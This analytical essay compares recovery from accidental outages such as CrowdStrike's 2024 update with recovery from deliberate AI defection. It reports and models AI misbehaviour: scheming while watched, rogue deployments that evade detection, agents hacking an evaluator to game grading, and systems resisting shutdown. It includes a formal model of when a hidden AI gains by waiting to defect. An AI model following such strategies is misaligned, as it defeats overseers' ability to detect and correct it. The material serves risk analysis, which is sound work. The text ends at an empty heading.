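# Constraints a deliberately defecting AI faces that an accidental software fault does not

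## How people recover from a software fault, and what a deliberate defector changes

Deliberate defection is when an AI system knowingly acts against the people it works for to pursue its own aims. A software fault is an unintended error in code or configuration that causes a failure. Either could stop many computers at once. People who write about AI risk disagree about how much past repairs of faults can teach us about surviving defection. Some worry that a hostile AI, unlike a fault, would respond to engineers' attempts to remove it. Others reply that a hostile AI would face constraints that a fault does not: it might give itself away early, it would have to coordinate with other systems in secret, it could prepare only part of what it needed, and it would run on equipment that people operate.

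### The outage of 19 July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor runs in the kernel, the innermost layer of Windows, where an unhandled error crashes the whole machine, not just one program. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company sends its sensors new configuration data several times a day so that they can recognise new methods of attack.

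On 19 July 2024, one of these routine updates contained a rule that the sensor could not carry out. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update's format had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The new rule required the 21st, so the sensor read past the end of its list and got an invalid memory address, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows devices, but it included machines at airlines, hospitals, payment systems and emergency phone services. The engineer who analysed the event for USENIX, an association of computing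 professionals, thought it was possibly the largest outage of digital systems to date.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had, because a crashed machine restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike advised customers to try rebooting first, preferably on a wired connection, because a machine sometimes stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. When that failed, somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, find the file, delete it and restart. Microsoft's support page *KB5042421* lists the steps and warns that a machine with an encrypted disk may also require a recovery key. Microsoft then released a USB tool that automated much of this. The *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), given by the CrowdStrike executive to a subcommittee of Congress, dates the company's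 own automated methods to 22 July, three days into the outage.

By 24 July more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online, and by the afternoon of 29 July about 99 percent were. These percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update. CrowdStrike says that number normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so the fleet was back to roughly its usual size within about ten days. But because the percentages cover every Windows machine that runs Falcon, including those that never crashed, they don't show what share of the 8.5 million affected machines people had repaired by any date.

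### What made the repair possible

Recovery conditions are the circumstances that let people repair an outage. The July 2024 repair relied on five of them. Outages at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers in 2022 and the internet company Cloudflare in 2025 suggest what happens when some of these conditions are weak.

The faulty file had a known name, folder and timestamp, so the same instructions worked on every machine. The file did not change or move when people began deleting it, whereas a defecting AI could change its behaviour or move to other machines once it noticed the repair.

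Engineers could also diagnose the cause. At Cloudflare that was harder, because the fault seemed to come and go. A database query rebuilt a configuration file every five minutes, and it produced a bad version only when it ran on a part of the database that staff had already updated. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, recalled that this pattern and a status page that happened to go down at the same time led staff to suspect an attack. They restored most traffic about three hours after the trouble began. The fault only appeared to move or adapt, but that appearance misled staff about the cause. A defector could mislead investigators deliberately, by making one kind of failure resemble another or by falsifying the records they read.

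People could also trust their repair tools and backups. CrowdStrike sent the corrected file through the same channel as the faulty one, and told customers with cloud machines that they could restore a snapshot from before 04:09. Cloudflare ended its outage by replacing its faulty file with an earlier version that its engineers knew was good. Even in 2024, this condition did not hold everywhere. Criminals circulated a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update that carried malware. *On the CrowdStrike Incident*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an administrator who could not start machines in safe mode because the outage had cut off access to the service that held the recovery keys. Mowshowitz also thought that a malicious update sent through the same channel could probably have wiped the machines permanently. A defector could corrupt backups and repair tools before causing any noticeable failure.

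Responders to the CrowdStrike outage could communicate, and Microsoft's engineers worked with CrowdStrike, Google and Amazon from the first days. Communication was harder at Rogers on 8 July 2022, when staff deleted a filter from some of its routers and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), staff lost service too because they relied on the company's own phones and internet connections, and the management network they would have used to reach the routers ran over the failed core. Rogers sent out SIM cards from other operators and dispatched technicians to the sites. At first staff had no error logs, and they had made several changes that night, any of which might have caused the crash. They took about 14 hours to find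 the cause, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. A defector could cut the channels that responders use, or send false instructions over them.

The repair also lasted. On 25 July CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and it now releases such updates in stages. The company says the failure cannot recur, which is reasonable for a counting error, but a defector could look for another way in after each repair.

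The Rogers outage is evidence against too pessimistic a view of recovery. Rogers lost communication and diagnosis together for most of a day. This delayed recovery, but once staff found the cause, they restored service step by step. However, nothing in the routers was trying to keep the technicians out, and nothing was attacking the backups. None of the three outages tests what happens when most of the conditions for recovery fail together and something works to keep them from being restored. Human attacks that damaged recovery tools come closer to testing this.

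Since 2024 Microsoft has made the slowest part of the repair faster. Sandhu (2025), in *Resilience in action for Windows devices*, announced quick machine recovery, which lets a PC that cannot start connect to Windows Update from a separate recovery environment and apply a fix without anyone touching the PC. At release it was off by default on the business and education editions. It works only if Microsoft has published a fix, as Miller (2025) points out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, and it does not return a PC to an earlier state. The feature clearly helps with accidents, but its benefit against a defector is less certain because it makes recovery depend more on a single update channel. It helps only as long as people can trust that channel.

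### The four constraints

The case so far treats a defector as a software fault with bad intentions added. The reply mentioned at the outset is that those intentions impose four constraints that an accidental fault doesn't face.

Early exposure is the risk that an AI reveals its aims through a small or failed act before it can do great harm, so that people can shut it down or retrain it. A software fault has no aims to conceal, so it does not face this risk. The mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values had been in CrowdStrike's sensor since February 2024 and went unnoticed for nearly five months. A stress test and four releases of new content did not expose it, because in all of them the 21st field held a wildcard, a setting that matches anything, so the sensor never had to read a value there. An AI with hostile aims would have to behave well whenever people might be watching and seek power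 later, which researchers call scheming. The ability to tell a test from real use, known as evaluation awareness, would help it do this.

If one AI system cannot do enough damage alone, several systems, or many copies of one, would have to secretly agree on when and how to act, even though people can read their messages. A software fault can cause widespread damage without coordination. Millions of machines crashed on the same day because they had all received the same file. This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Copies of a single AI model share their training, which raises the question of whether they could also coordinate to some extent without communicating.

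An AI could prepare only part of what it would need to defect successfully. Each step takes access, time or computing power that someone may be tracking, and the AI cannot fully rehearse the defection without giving itself away. An accidental fault, such as the one in the CrowdStrike update, can do damage without any planning.

Dependence on human-run infrastructure is the most obvious of the four constraints. AI systems run in data centres that people supply with electricity, spare parts and repairs, so an AI that disabled this infrastructure would disable itself too. This does not constrain a software fault, which has no goals that depend on it continuing to run. The Falcon sensor, for example, crashed the machines it was running on and itself with them. The constraint would not apply to a self-sufficient AI, meaning one with enough robots, factories and power supply to maintain and expand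 itself without human labour.

The constraints on a defector are tied to the conditions that let people recover. A fault has no plan, so it leaves the backups alone and never risks discovery by tampering with them. A defector that wants to deprive people of their backups, tools or means of communication has to take extra steps for each, and somebody might notice any of those steps. The risk to the defector depends on how closely people are watching and how quickly they understand what they see.

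### The question

Whether the constraints on carrying out a defection compensate for the missing recovery conditions depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a failure of a given size begins in some period, and let q be the chance that people cannot reverse it once it has begun. The chance of an irreversible failure is then p × q. For software faults, p is not small, since the three outages above fell within three and a half years. But q has been very low, and in each of the three cases service was back to normal, or nearly so, within two weeks. For deliberate defection, the constraints lower p and the missing recovery conditions raise q. The worst outcome that q covers is takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, whether or not anybody dies.

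Suppose, with an invented figure, that a defector's interference makes a failure a hundred times as likely to be permanent as an accident of the same size. The constraints on the defector offset this only if they make such failures at least a hundred times rarer than those accidents. Showing that defection is difficult, or that it faces more obstacles than an accident does, would not be enough. If the constraints made these failures only ten times rarer, the risk of permanent loss from defection would still be ten times the risk from accidents.

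The two quantities also depend on each other, because a defector, unlike a fault, chooses when to act. An AI that could wait, as in the scenarios that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Holden Karnofsky have described, would act when the constraints were weak and q was high. Dependence on human-run infrastructure discourages an attempt, which lowers p. It may also lower q, since people who still control the power supply can switch machines off whether or not they have worked out what went wrong.

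## The case that deliberate defection is harder than an accident

The CrowdStrike update crashed millions of machines at once without anyone planning it. An AI that wanted to do this much damage on purpose would have to gain control of a similar update channel and get past the four constraints in turn. Sceptics about AI takeover argue that very few attempts would get through all of that. They are mostly arguing that p is very small.

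### From intelligence to physical power

One critic, writing for effective altruists, examined how the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Karnofsky describe an AI takeover. In their accounts, AI systems speed up science, use the results to build new weapons, and recruit people to do work the systems cannot. The critic thought all three writers paid too little attention to how hard each of these steps is.

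Academics publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet the critic saw no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. If a shortage of data, instruments or earlier ideas is limiting progress, adding researchers may not help much, whether they are people or AIs. AlphaZero, a program that writers on AI takeover often mention, overtook human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. A program can't do research by playing against itself, because the answers have to come from experiments. The paper count is weaker evidence than the point about Go, because it measures how much people publish and is a poor guide to what would happen if researchers thought and shared ideas many times faster.

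Weapons take even longer. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. To build a new weapon, an AI would need factories, materials, tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work, and it would have to keep all of this secret. One reader replied that expert video game players finish a game much faster than good ordinary players do, even under the same rules, so a very intelligent AI might need far fewer experiments. The reader added that only one of many possible technologies would have to be this easy to develop. However, the comparison with games partly supports the original argument, since expert players get fast by replaying the same game many times, and a defector could not practise like that without risking discovery.

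The critic also doubted that an AI could command many people through text and video. Napoleon won followers partly through his presence and his record. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him, and governments could freeze its money. But many people have ruled through others without holding office, and developers train AI models on huge amounts of human conversation.

Another critic tried to fit one of Karnofsky's scenarios into the world of 2036. In the scenario, whoever trains the first human-level AI already has enough computing power to run up to hundreds of millions of copies of it for a year, and the copies conspire against people. The critic doubted that anyone could find useful work for so many copies in the six months to two years before rivals caught up. A manager suddenly given a million new staff would first need job descriptions and a hierarchy, and new products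 would need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval.

This critic still found a takeover plausible. Rival governments might build AI sites with their own power supplies and isolated staff, which would give a defector much of what it needed. Copies of one model might also understand each other well enough to cooperate, although humans still struggle to make credible promises after evolving together for hundreds of thousands of years. The critique therefore complicates Karnofsky's scenario but doesn't make it much less likely.

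### Control outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they think people can limit how much power a capable system gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that before anyone lets a system make important decisions, it has to work reliably on less important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal when told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This would probably catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it is less likely to catch a scheming AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", albeit an important one. Developers already test for deception and can examine a model's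 internal workings, and advances in AI also improve the tools for detecting it. The two acknowledge that how much the internal examination helps depends on how well researchers learn to interpret what they find.

Besides detection, they recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, designing its actions so that people can undo them, and strengthening defences at likely targets, such as critical infrastructure. These defences would work against a hostile AI for the same reasons they work against human criminals. Some of them would lower q as well as p, because people can recover more easily from actions they can undo.

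The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think needs a separate analysis. They also accept that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. Like the CrowdStrike update, such an agent could reach a very large number of machines through a single route. They propose preventing control from becoming that concentrated, so their optimism depends partly on whether companies and governments do this.

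Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument more boldly in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that controlling an AI without first aligning its aims with its developers' intentions "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this claim and five others, including that advanced AI will spread slowly.

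Kapoor and Narayanan were more cautious a year later, after hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they treated control as an unsolved problem, no longer as an easy one, and argued that progress on it can keep pace if investment does. On that view, p depends on how much AI companies choose to spend.

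Narayanan also expects delay to help. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said that many bottlenecks lie between rising capability and its effects, good or bad, and that he expects the changes to take decades. Slow adoption would leave a defector with fewer systems to attack. But some bottlenecks hold back useful work much more than sabotage. An AI that wants to disable a network doesn't need the trials, regulatory approval and customers that a company with a new drug does.

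### Multiplying the hurdles

These objections describe defection as a series of hurdles. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of risk conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions at once, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. In a conjunctive model, disaster can't be more likely than the least likely of its conditions. People who worry about takeover use this kind of reasoning too. The paper's example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, whose premises include that there are strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan, and that ones that never seek power are much harder to build.

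Suppose a defector must get past all four constraints and has an even chance at each. If the four are independent, its chance of getting past them all is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a list of moderately difficult steps can be so reassuring.

Now suppose that half of all possible AIs pass each hurdle 90 percent of the time, and the other half pass each hurdle only 10 percent of the time. Half would still pass any single hurdle, but a randomly chosen AI's chance of passing all four is now (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2, or about 33 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the more capable half, who pass all four about 66 percent of the time, while the others do so about once in ten thousand attempts.

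| Hurdles passed | Independent hurdles | Hurdles that depend on one ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 25% | 41% |
| Three | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Four | 6.25% | 32.8% |

The figures differ because each hurdle filters out the weaker AIs. Nine in ten of the AIs that pass the first hurdle belong to the more capable half, so 82 percent also pass the second. About 89 percent of those pass the third, and about 90 percent of those that remain pass the fourth.

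Forecasters sometimes use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for estimating the later steps of a process without allowing for the success of the earlier ones. The statistician Nate Silver once split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and gave him little chance of getting through them all. His critics thought his estimates for the later stages didn't fully account for Trump having won the earlier ones. People also dislike giving any step a probability close to 100 percent, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80 percent each, for example, have a combined probability of about 11 percent.

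Multiplication is still the right method if each probability assumes that the AI has passed all the earlier hurdles. People who argue that disaster is likely can make the opposite mistake. If they list ten independent routes to disaster and cautiously give each a 20 percent chance, the combined chance of disaster is about 89 percent.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of catastrophe claims for Breakthrough Journal, calls for close scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise risk estimates. The 6 percent figure needs the same scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't endorse it, since they think we have neither similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate AI risk. Their case rests on the controls themselves, so a mistake in the multiplication doesn't refute it, but whether those controls would fail separately or together still matters to the argument.

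### Whether one ability clears every hurdle

The most obvious factor that could link the hurdles is capability. An AI that plans and predicts people well would probably be better at hiding its aims, choosing which preparations matter, persuading people to do physical work for it and predicting what other AIs will do.

Image generators show that skills which look separate can improve together. Programs now handle composition, colour and many other problems in the same picture, though a sceptic could once have multiplied the chances of solving each one and concluded that success was unlikely. But these programs improved through many bad early versions, whose pictures did little harm, while a defecting AI's early failures could get it shut down.

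The safeguards could also fail together because the same people maintain them. A developer that doesn't read its monitoring logs may be careless about access too, and slow to investigate odd behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. They add that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. This is close to admitting that the barriers could fail together. But they argue that many limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

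Other sceptics can answer that overcoming each hurdle takes something different. Secrecy depends partly on what people record and read. Physical work takes machines, materials and time, however clever the planner is. Trust among agents may not improve with capability, because a more capable partner is also better at betrayal. The first of the two critics noted that many intelligent people have few social skills.

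Suppose early exposure and preparation depend on the same ability, as in the example above, while coordination and dependence on human-run infrastructure each remain an independent 50 percent chance. The chance of passing all four hurdles is then 0.41 × 0.25, or about 10 percent. If three of the hurdles depend on that ability and one does not, the chance is about 18 percent.

Passing one hurdle could also make the next one harder. An AI that recruits more helpers can get more physical work done, but each helper is another person who might report it. If the hurdles interact this way, the true figure could be below 6 percent. Sceptics are right that nobody should assume an AI that passes one hurdle will pass the others, but they can't assume the hurdles are independent either.

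### What the sceptics have to show

The sceptical case could succeed even if the hurdles aren't independent, as long as there is one that even a very capable AI would nearly always fail. If the more capable AIs passed each of three hurdles 90 percent of the time but the fourth only 2 percent of the time, they would pass all four about 1.5 percent of the time. Physical dependence is probably the best candidate for the fourth hurdle, since an AI can't build a power station just by thinking faster, and if it killed everyone it would lose the people who maintain its computers.

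To prevent irreversible harm, that hurdle would have to block every route to it. The longest delays the critics describe come from building new weapons and factories. A defector that used software already installed on millions of machines could do lasting damage without building either, even if it could not take control.

Sceptics also have to consider how many attempts there might be. If each attempt has a 6 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 46 percent. If people notice the failures, they might learn from them and make later attempts harder.

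In the earlier example, the constraints had to make failures from defection at least a hundred times rarer than accidents of the same size. If AIs attempted defection as often as those accidents happen, a 6 percent success rate would make successful defections only about sixteen times rarer, and a 33 percent rate only about three times rarer. To reach a hundred, sceptics would have to show that the constraints stop about 99 in 100 attempts, or that AIs would attempt defection far less often than accidents happen.

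## The case that a defector can wait until the constraints weaken

A defecting AI can choose when to act, and estimating how many attempts would fail doesn't account for this. If patient AIs behaved well while people came to depend on them, most of the failed attempts people saw would come from AIs that didn't wait, so a low success rate among those attempts would be little reassurance about the patient ones.

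### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In the scenario Christiano published in 2019, developers train AI systems by searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping the ones that score well. Some of these may be ways of gaining influence, and they would score well because people give more responsibility to a system that performs well. If developers favoured systems that seemed well behaved, seeming well behaved would become the best route to influence. Christiano didn't claim to know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

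In their early years, these systems would be useful and look harmless. A few would misbehave openly. An automated company might run off with its money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and defend itself when people tried to switch it off. People would deal with these cases as they came up. If they dealt with them well, they might never see the kind of medium-sized failure that could persuade them to pay for an expensive solution.

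Meanwhile people would hand over more work, until they could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system could gain more from a breakdown than from good behaviour. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since recovery would first become impossible at a moment of weakness. A few systems would fail under the strain, pushing others into conditions they had never met in training, and the failures would spread. The CrowdStrike outage was also a correlated failure, but people could delete the file that caused it. In Christiano's scenario, the systems that caused the failure would keep running, and people probably could not remove them.

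This would weaken two of the constraints. People would already have given the systems much of what they needed, so the systems would have less to prepare in secret. A public crisis could also act as a signal, so systems that had never communicated might act at about the same time.

Readers disputed whether AI systems would defect together. One argued that the most influential systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a breakdown. This reader compared the situation to every national leader launching a coup at once, which the world might not recover from but which is unlikely unless leaders can commit to such a plan. Another replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same era without strong agreements, and that AI systems might expect people to take back the systems' influence if the systems did nothing. A third noted that each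 system would be tempted to move before the others, and early movers might alert people.

The scenario also does not specify what the systems would have to control before a failure became irreversible. Controlling armies is much harder than controlling payments or electricity. In Christiano's own median outcome, people solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

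In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky argued that AIs only about as capable as people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He assumed that training the first such AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until they numbered in the billions.

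Karnofsky put off the question of why AIs would turn against people and asked what would happen if they did. He expected such AIs to behave most of the time while their numbers grew. He compared them to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a chance to act together. He thought people might catch some AIs stealing or lying, but he didn't think this would make the whole world stop using AI.

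People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AIs, and that they would need somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent property and computers for them, or they might work for themselves on a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. Once they had a base, they could expand it until people hesitated to attack it. Keeping AIs scarce wouldn't necessarily help, because a single AI that got free would find plenty of computers and few other AIs competing for them.

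Karnofsky also doubted that a balance of power would protect people. If AIs in different companies and countries had more in common with each other than with their owners, the outcome would depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humanity. This assumes that the AIs would cooperate, and he wrote little about how, beyond noting that they could, for instance, email each other.

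### Cotra's rogue deployment

In Cotra's version of the argument, the defector waits inside a single AI company. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, where she studies how people might lose control of AI. She also helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 she forecast that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running without their developer's knowledge or authority, possibly on the developer's own computers. She wrote that she was speaking only for herself, not for METR or the other investigators.

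In her account, the agents would first get hold of a small share of the company's computing power, then interfere with the systems meant to detect them. The company would keep training better models, and the agents would try to recruit each new one, which would make the group more capable and harder to detect. As the company handed more of its research and operations to AI, the group could come to control the company and the development of later models. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models.

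In an interview a few weeks later (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*, 2026), Cotra imagined a group that started with 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents. She said their activity would be hard to distinguish from all the work that staff had willingly given to AI. Ordinary AI agents make odd mistakes, so anyone who noticed a strange error in a report would probably blame carelessness.

Before the attack, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that AI agents might sabotage safety work and create an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers. It added that a rogue employee could cause the same kind of harm.

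Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. "Halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring distance to takeover. Her six-month forecast covers only the first step, the rogue deployment, and she didn't put a date on the rest, so it doesn't conflict with one reader's reply that hardly any route to a takeover would be open within six months. She told Dwarkesh Podcast that a dramatic improvement in companies' security could prevent a rogue deployment, and that she lacked the expertise and inside knowledge to judge fully how hard one would be.

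She accepted that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice the group, but she didn't think it was obvious that they would catch it even if the process took twice as long.

### When waiting pays

Whether time helps the defector or the people looking for it depends on two rates. Let S(t) be the chance that an attempt would succeed if the AI made it after t months, and let h be the monthly rate at which people expose AIs that wait. If h is constant, the chance that the AI is still hidden after t months is e^(−ht). The chance that it both stays hidden and then succeeds is

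J(t) = S(t) × e^(−ht).

J changes at the rate e^(−ht) × (S′ − hS), where S′ is how fast S rises. This rate is positive when S′/S is greater than h, so the defector gains by waiting as long as the monthly percentage growth in its chance of success exceeds the monthly risk of exposure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that S starts at 1 percent and doubles every six months. S then grows at about 11.6 percent a month, so the defector does better by waiting if h is below that rate.

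| Months waited | Chance of success if still hidden | Joint chance, h = 5% a month | Joint chance, h = 15% a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 18 | 8% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 16% | 4.8% | 0.4% |

With h at 5 percent, two years of waiting raise the joint chance to about 5 percent. With h at 15 percent, the same wait cuts it to about 0.4 percent. So if developers watched closely enough to triple the rate of exposure, even a patient AI would do better by acting at once, when it would almost certainly fail. Slowing the growth of S would have the same effect.

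Even at 5 percent, people would expose about 70 percent of the waiting AIs within the two years. S also can't keep doubling, because it can't go above 100 percent. If its growth slowed along an ordinary S-shaped curve, the AI would do best to act after about three and a half years. An attempt then would have a 57 percent chance of success, but the AI would have only a 12 percent chance of staying hidden that long, so its overall chance of success would be about 7 percent. Waiting can therefore be the AI's best plan even if it would usually end in exposure.

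The rule also exposes a problem with Karnofsky's numbers. If any copy can give the plan away, the copies' risks add up. A thousand copies that each had a 0.02 percent chance of slipping each month would have a combined rate of 20 percent a month, which is too high for waiting to be worthwhile in this example. With 300 million copies, waiting would be worthwhile only if each copy slipped no more than about once in 2.6 billion months. The plan could survive many more slips than that if people treated each as an isolated fault, as Karnofsky expected them to. A lot depends on whether people who catch one copy investigate the rest.

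*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a similar choice in conflicts between states, where an attacker has a secret way into a rival's computers and may lose it by using it. Persistence is the chance that this access survives a year unused, and stealth is the chance that it survives being used. In the paper's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and stealth is half of persistence. The attacker should act on any roll if persistence is 10 percent, but wait for a four or higher if it is 100 percent.

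In this model, low stealth, high persistence and rare events with very large stakes favour waiting. An attempted takeover would have low stealth, because failure would reveal the plan, and its stakes would be enormous. Its persistence is less certain. An exposure rate of 5 percent a month leaves a 55 percent chance of lasting a year, and with persistence at about that level, the attacker in the die example should pass up nothing higher than a one. The case for a patient AI therefore depends heavily on how large the stakes are, or on the AI's chances of success improving with time.

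Axelrod and Iliev also discuss Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four flaws unknown to the makers of the software it attacked. Axelrod and Iliev thought this probably gave Stuxnet low persistence and put its designers under pressure to use it soon. An AI whose plan needed several weaknesses to stay open would be under the same pressure, since people could ruin the plan by fixing any one of them, perhaps without knowing the plan existed.

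Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* proposes a rival model, partly because some of the quantities in the earlier one are hard to measure. The problem is worse with AI, because estimating h requires knowing how many AIs are waiting, and developers can count only the ones they catch.

### The window between hiding and winning

The example kept h fixed, but a more capable AI would probably be better at hiding. One AI safety researcher has described what could follow if AIs can reliably hide their aims at capability level X but could win by acting together only at a much higher level, Y. Between the two levels, AIs would hide successfully and have no reason to act yet. In the waiting rule, h would fall towards zero at X, while S would stay low until Y.

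People would then see attempts only from AIs below X. They could study those AIs to develop ways of preventing scheming, but the methods would have to keep working up to Y. AIs just below X would be the most useful to study and the hardest to catch. If a method seemed to stop these AIs from scheming, developers couldn't be sure whether it had changed the AIs' aims or made the AIs slightly better at hiding them. A low success rate among attempts below X would be weak evidence about AIs above X.

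The argument depends on whether AIs become able to hide reliably before they become able to win. If the ability to win came first, developers would probably catch some schemers while there was still time to learn from them.

The researcher was replying to a colleague who expected harmful tendencies to grow gradually from one model to the next. Each new model is used in more settings than the last, so the colleague thought people would see smaller harms well before anything that could kill everyone. The window would matter only if a model started acting covertly, cared about nothing except takeover and was content to leave the takeover to a later model. The colleague found that combination unlikely, but agreed that if all the models built into the world's infrastructure turned malicious at once, the damage could include human extinction.

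Much of this disagreement is about what AIs would want. An AI with modest aims, such as passing a test or gaining more computing power, can get something by cheating now and will sometimes get caught. An AI that wants only what a takeover would bring has no use for small gains. Both researchers agreed that studying scheming in current models can teach people something. The one who proposed the window added that developers may have little time and few different schemers to study, and that what they learn might not apply to the next model.

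### What lying costs a defender

A waiting AI could also be running some of the machines that people rely on to detect problems. Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, gives one measure of how hard this is to guard against. Engineers often keep the same records on several machines so that the service survives if some of them fail. The machines have to agree on every change, and engineers call this agreement consensus.

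Standard methods need 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f that crash, and 3f + 1 to tolerate f that send false messages. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives Paxos as an example of the first and PBFT as an example of the second. To tolerate ten faulty machines, a system needs 21 machines if the faulty ones only crash and 31 if they send false messages.

The difference comes from how much two groups of machines must overlap. Because f machines may never reply, a system of n machines must be able to decide after receiving replies from n − f of them. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f machines. If faulty machines only crash, one shared machine is enough to pass on an earlier decision, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If faulty machines can send false messages, f of the shared machines might do so, so the groups must share at least f + 1 machines, and n must be at least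 3f + 1.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease explained the figure for liars in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) with a story about an army. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants compare what they heard. If the first was ordered to attack and the second reports an order to retreat, the first can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. With a third lieutenant, each can take the majority of three reports, and one traitor can no longer lead the loyal lieutenants to different decisions.

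Their proof assumes that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent each one and can tell when one is missing, and that messages carry no unforgeable signature. The number of machines needed depends on these assumptions, and *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) sets out how it changes for networks with different kinds of delay. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, covers the effect of signatures.

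| What f faulty machines may do | Delays have a limit only eventually | Delays have a known limit throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | 2f + 1 | f + 1 |
| Lie, when messages are unsigned | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Lie, when messages are signed | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

Guarding against machines that send false messages also adds delay. According to *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021), most protocols that do this with the minimum of 3f + 1 machines needed to tolerate f faulty ones take at least three message delays to agree in the ordinary case, compared with two for many protocols that handle only crashes.

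These extra requirements are moderate, at about 50% more machines and one more delay. They also apply to some accidental faults, because a "lying" machine in this theory is any machine that may send wrong or conflicting information, and a broken part can cause that. Malice matters more for the signatures. Lamport and colleagues noted that a malfunctioning machine would produce a valid signature only by luck, so a simple scheme is enough to guard against it. If an intelligent opponent controls the machine, the defender needs cryptography.

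The limit on f is a bigger problem for the defender. A system of 31 machines is safe if ten misbehave, but the guarantee no longer holds if eleven do. A patient AI that controlled ten could have them all behave correctly until it controlled an eleventh, and checks on their behaviour before then would find nothing wrong. If copies of a single model ran all 31, they might all defect together, and adding more copies wouldn't help. The defender would need machines that were unlikely to fail for the same reason, for instance because different models or people ran them.

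### Why an AI might not be able to wait

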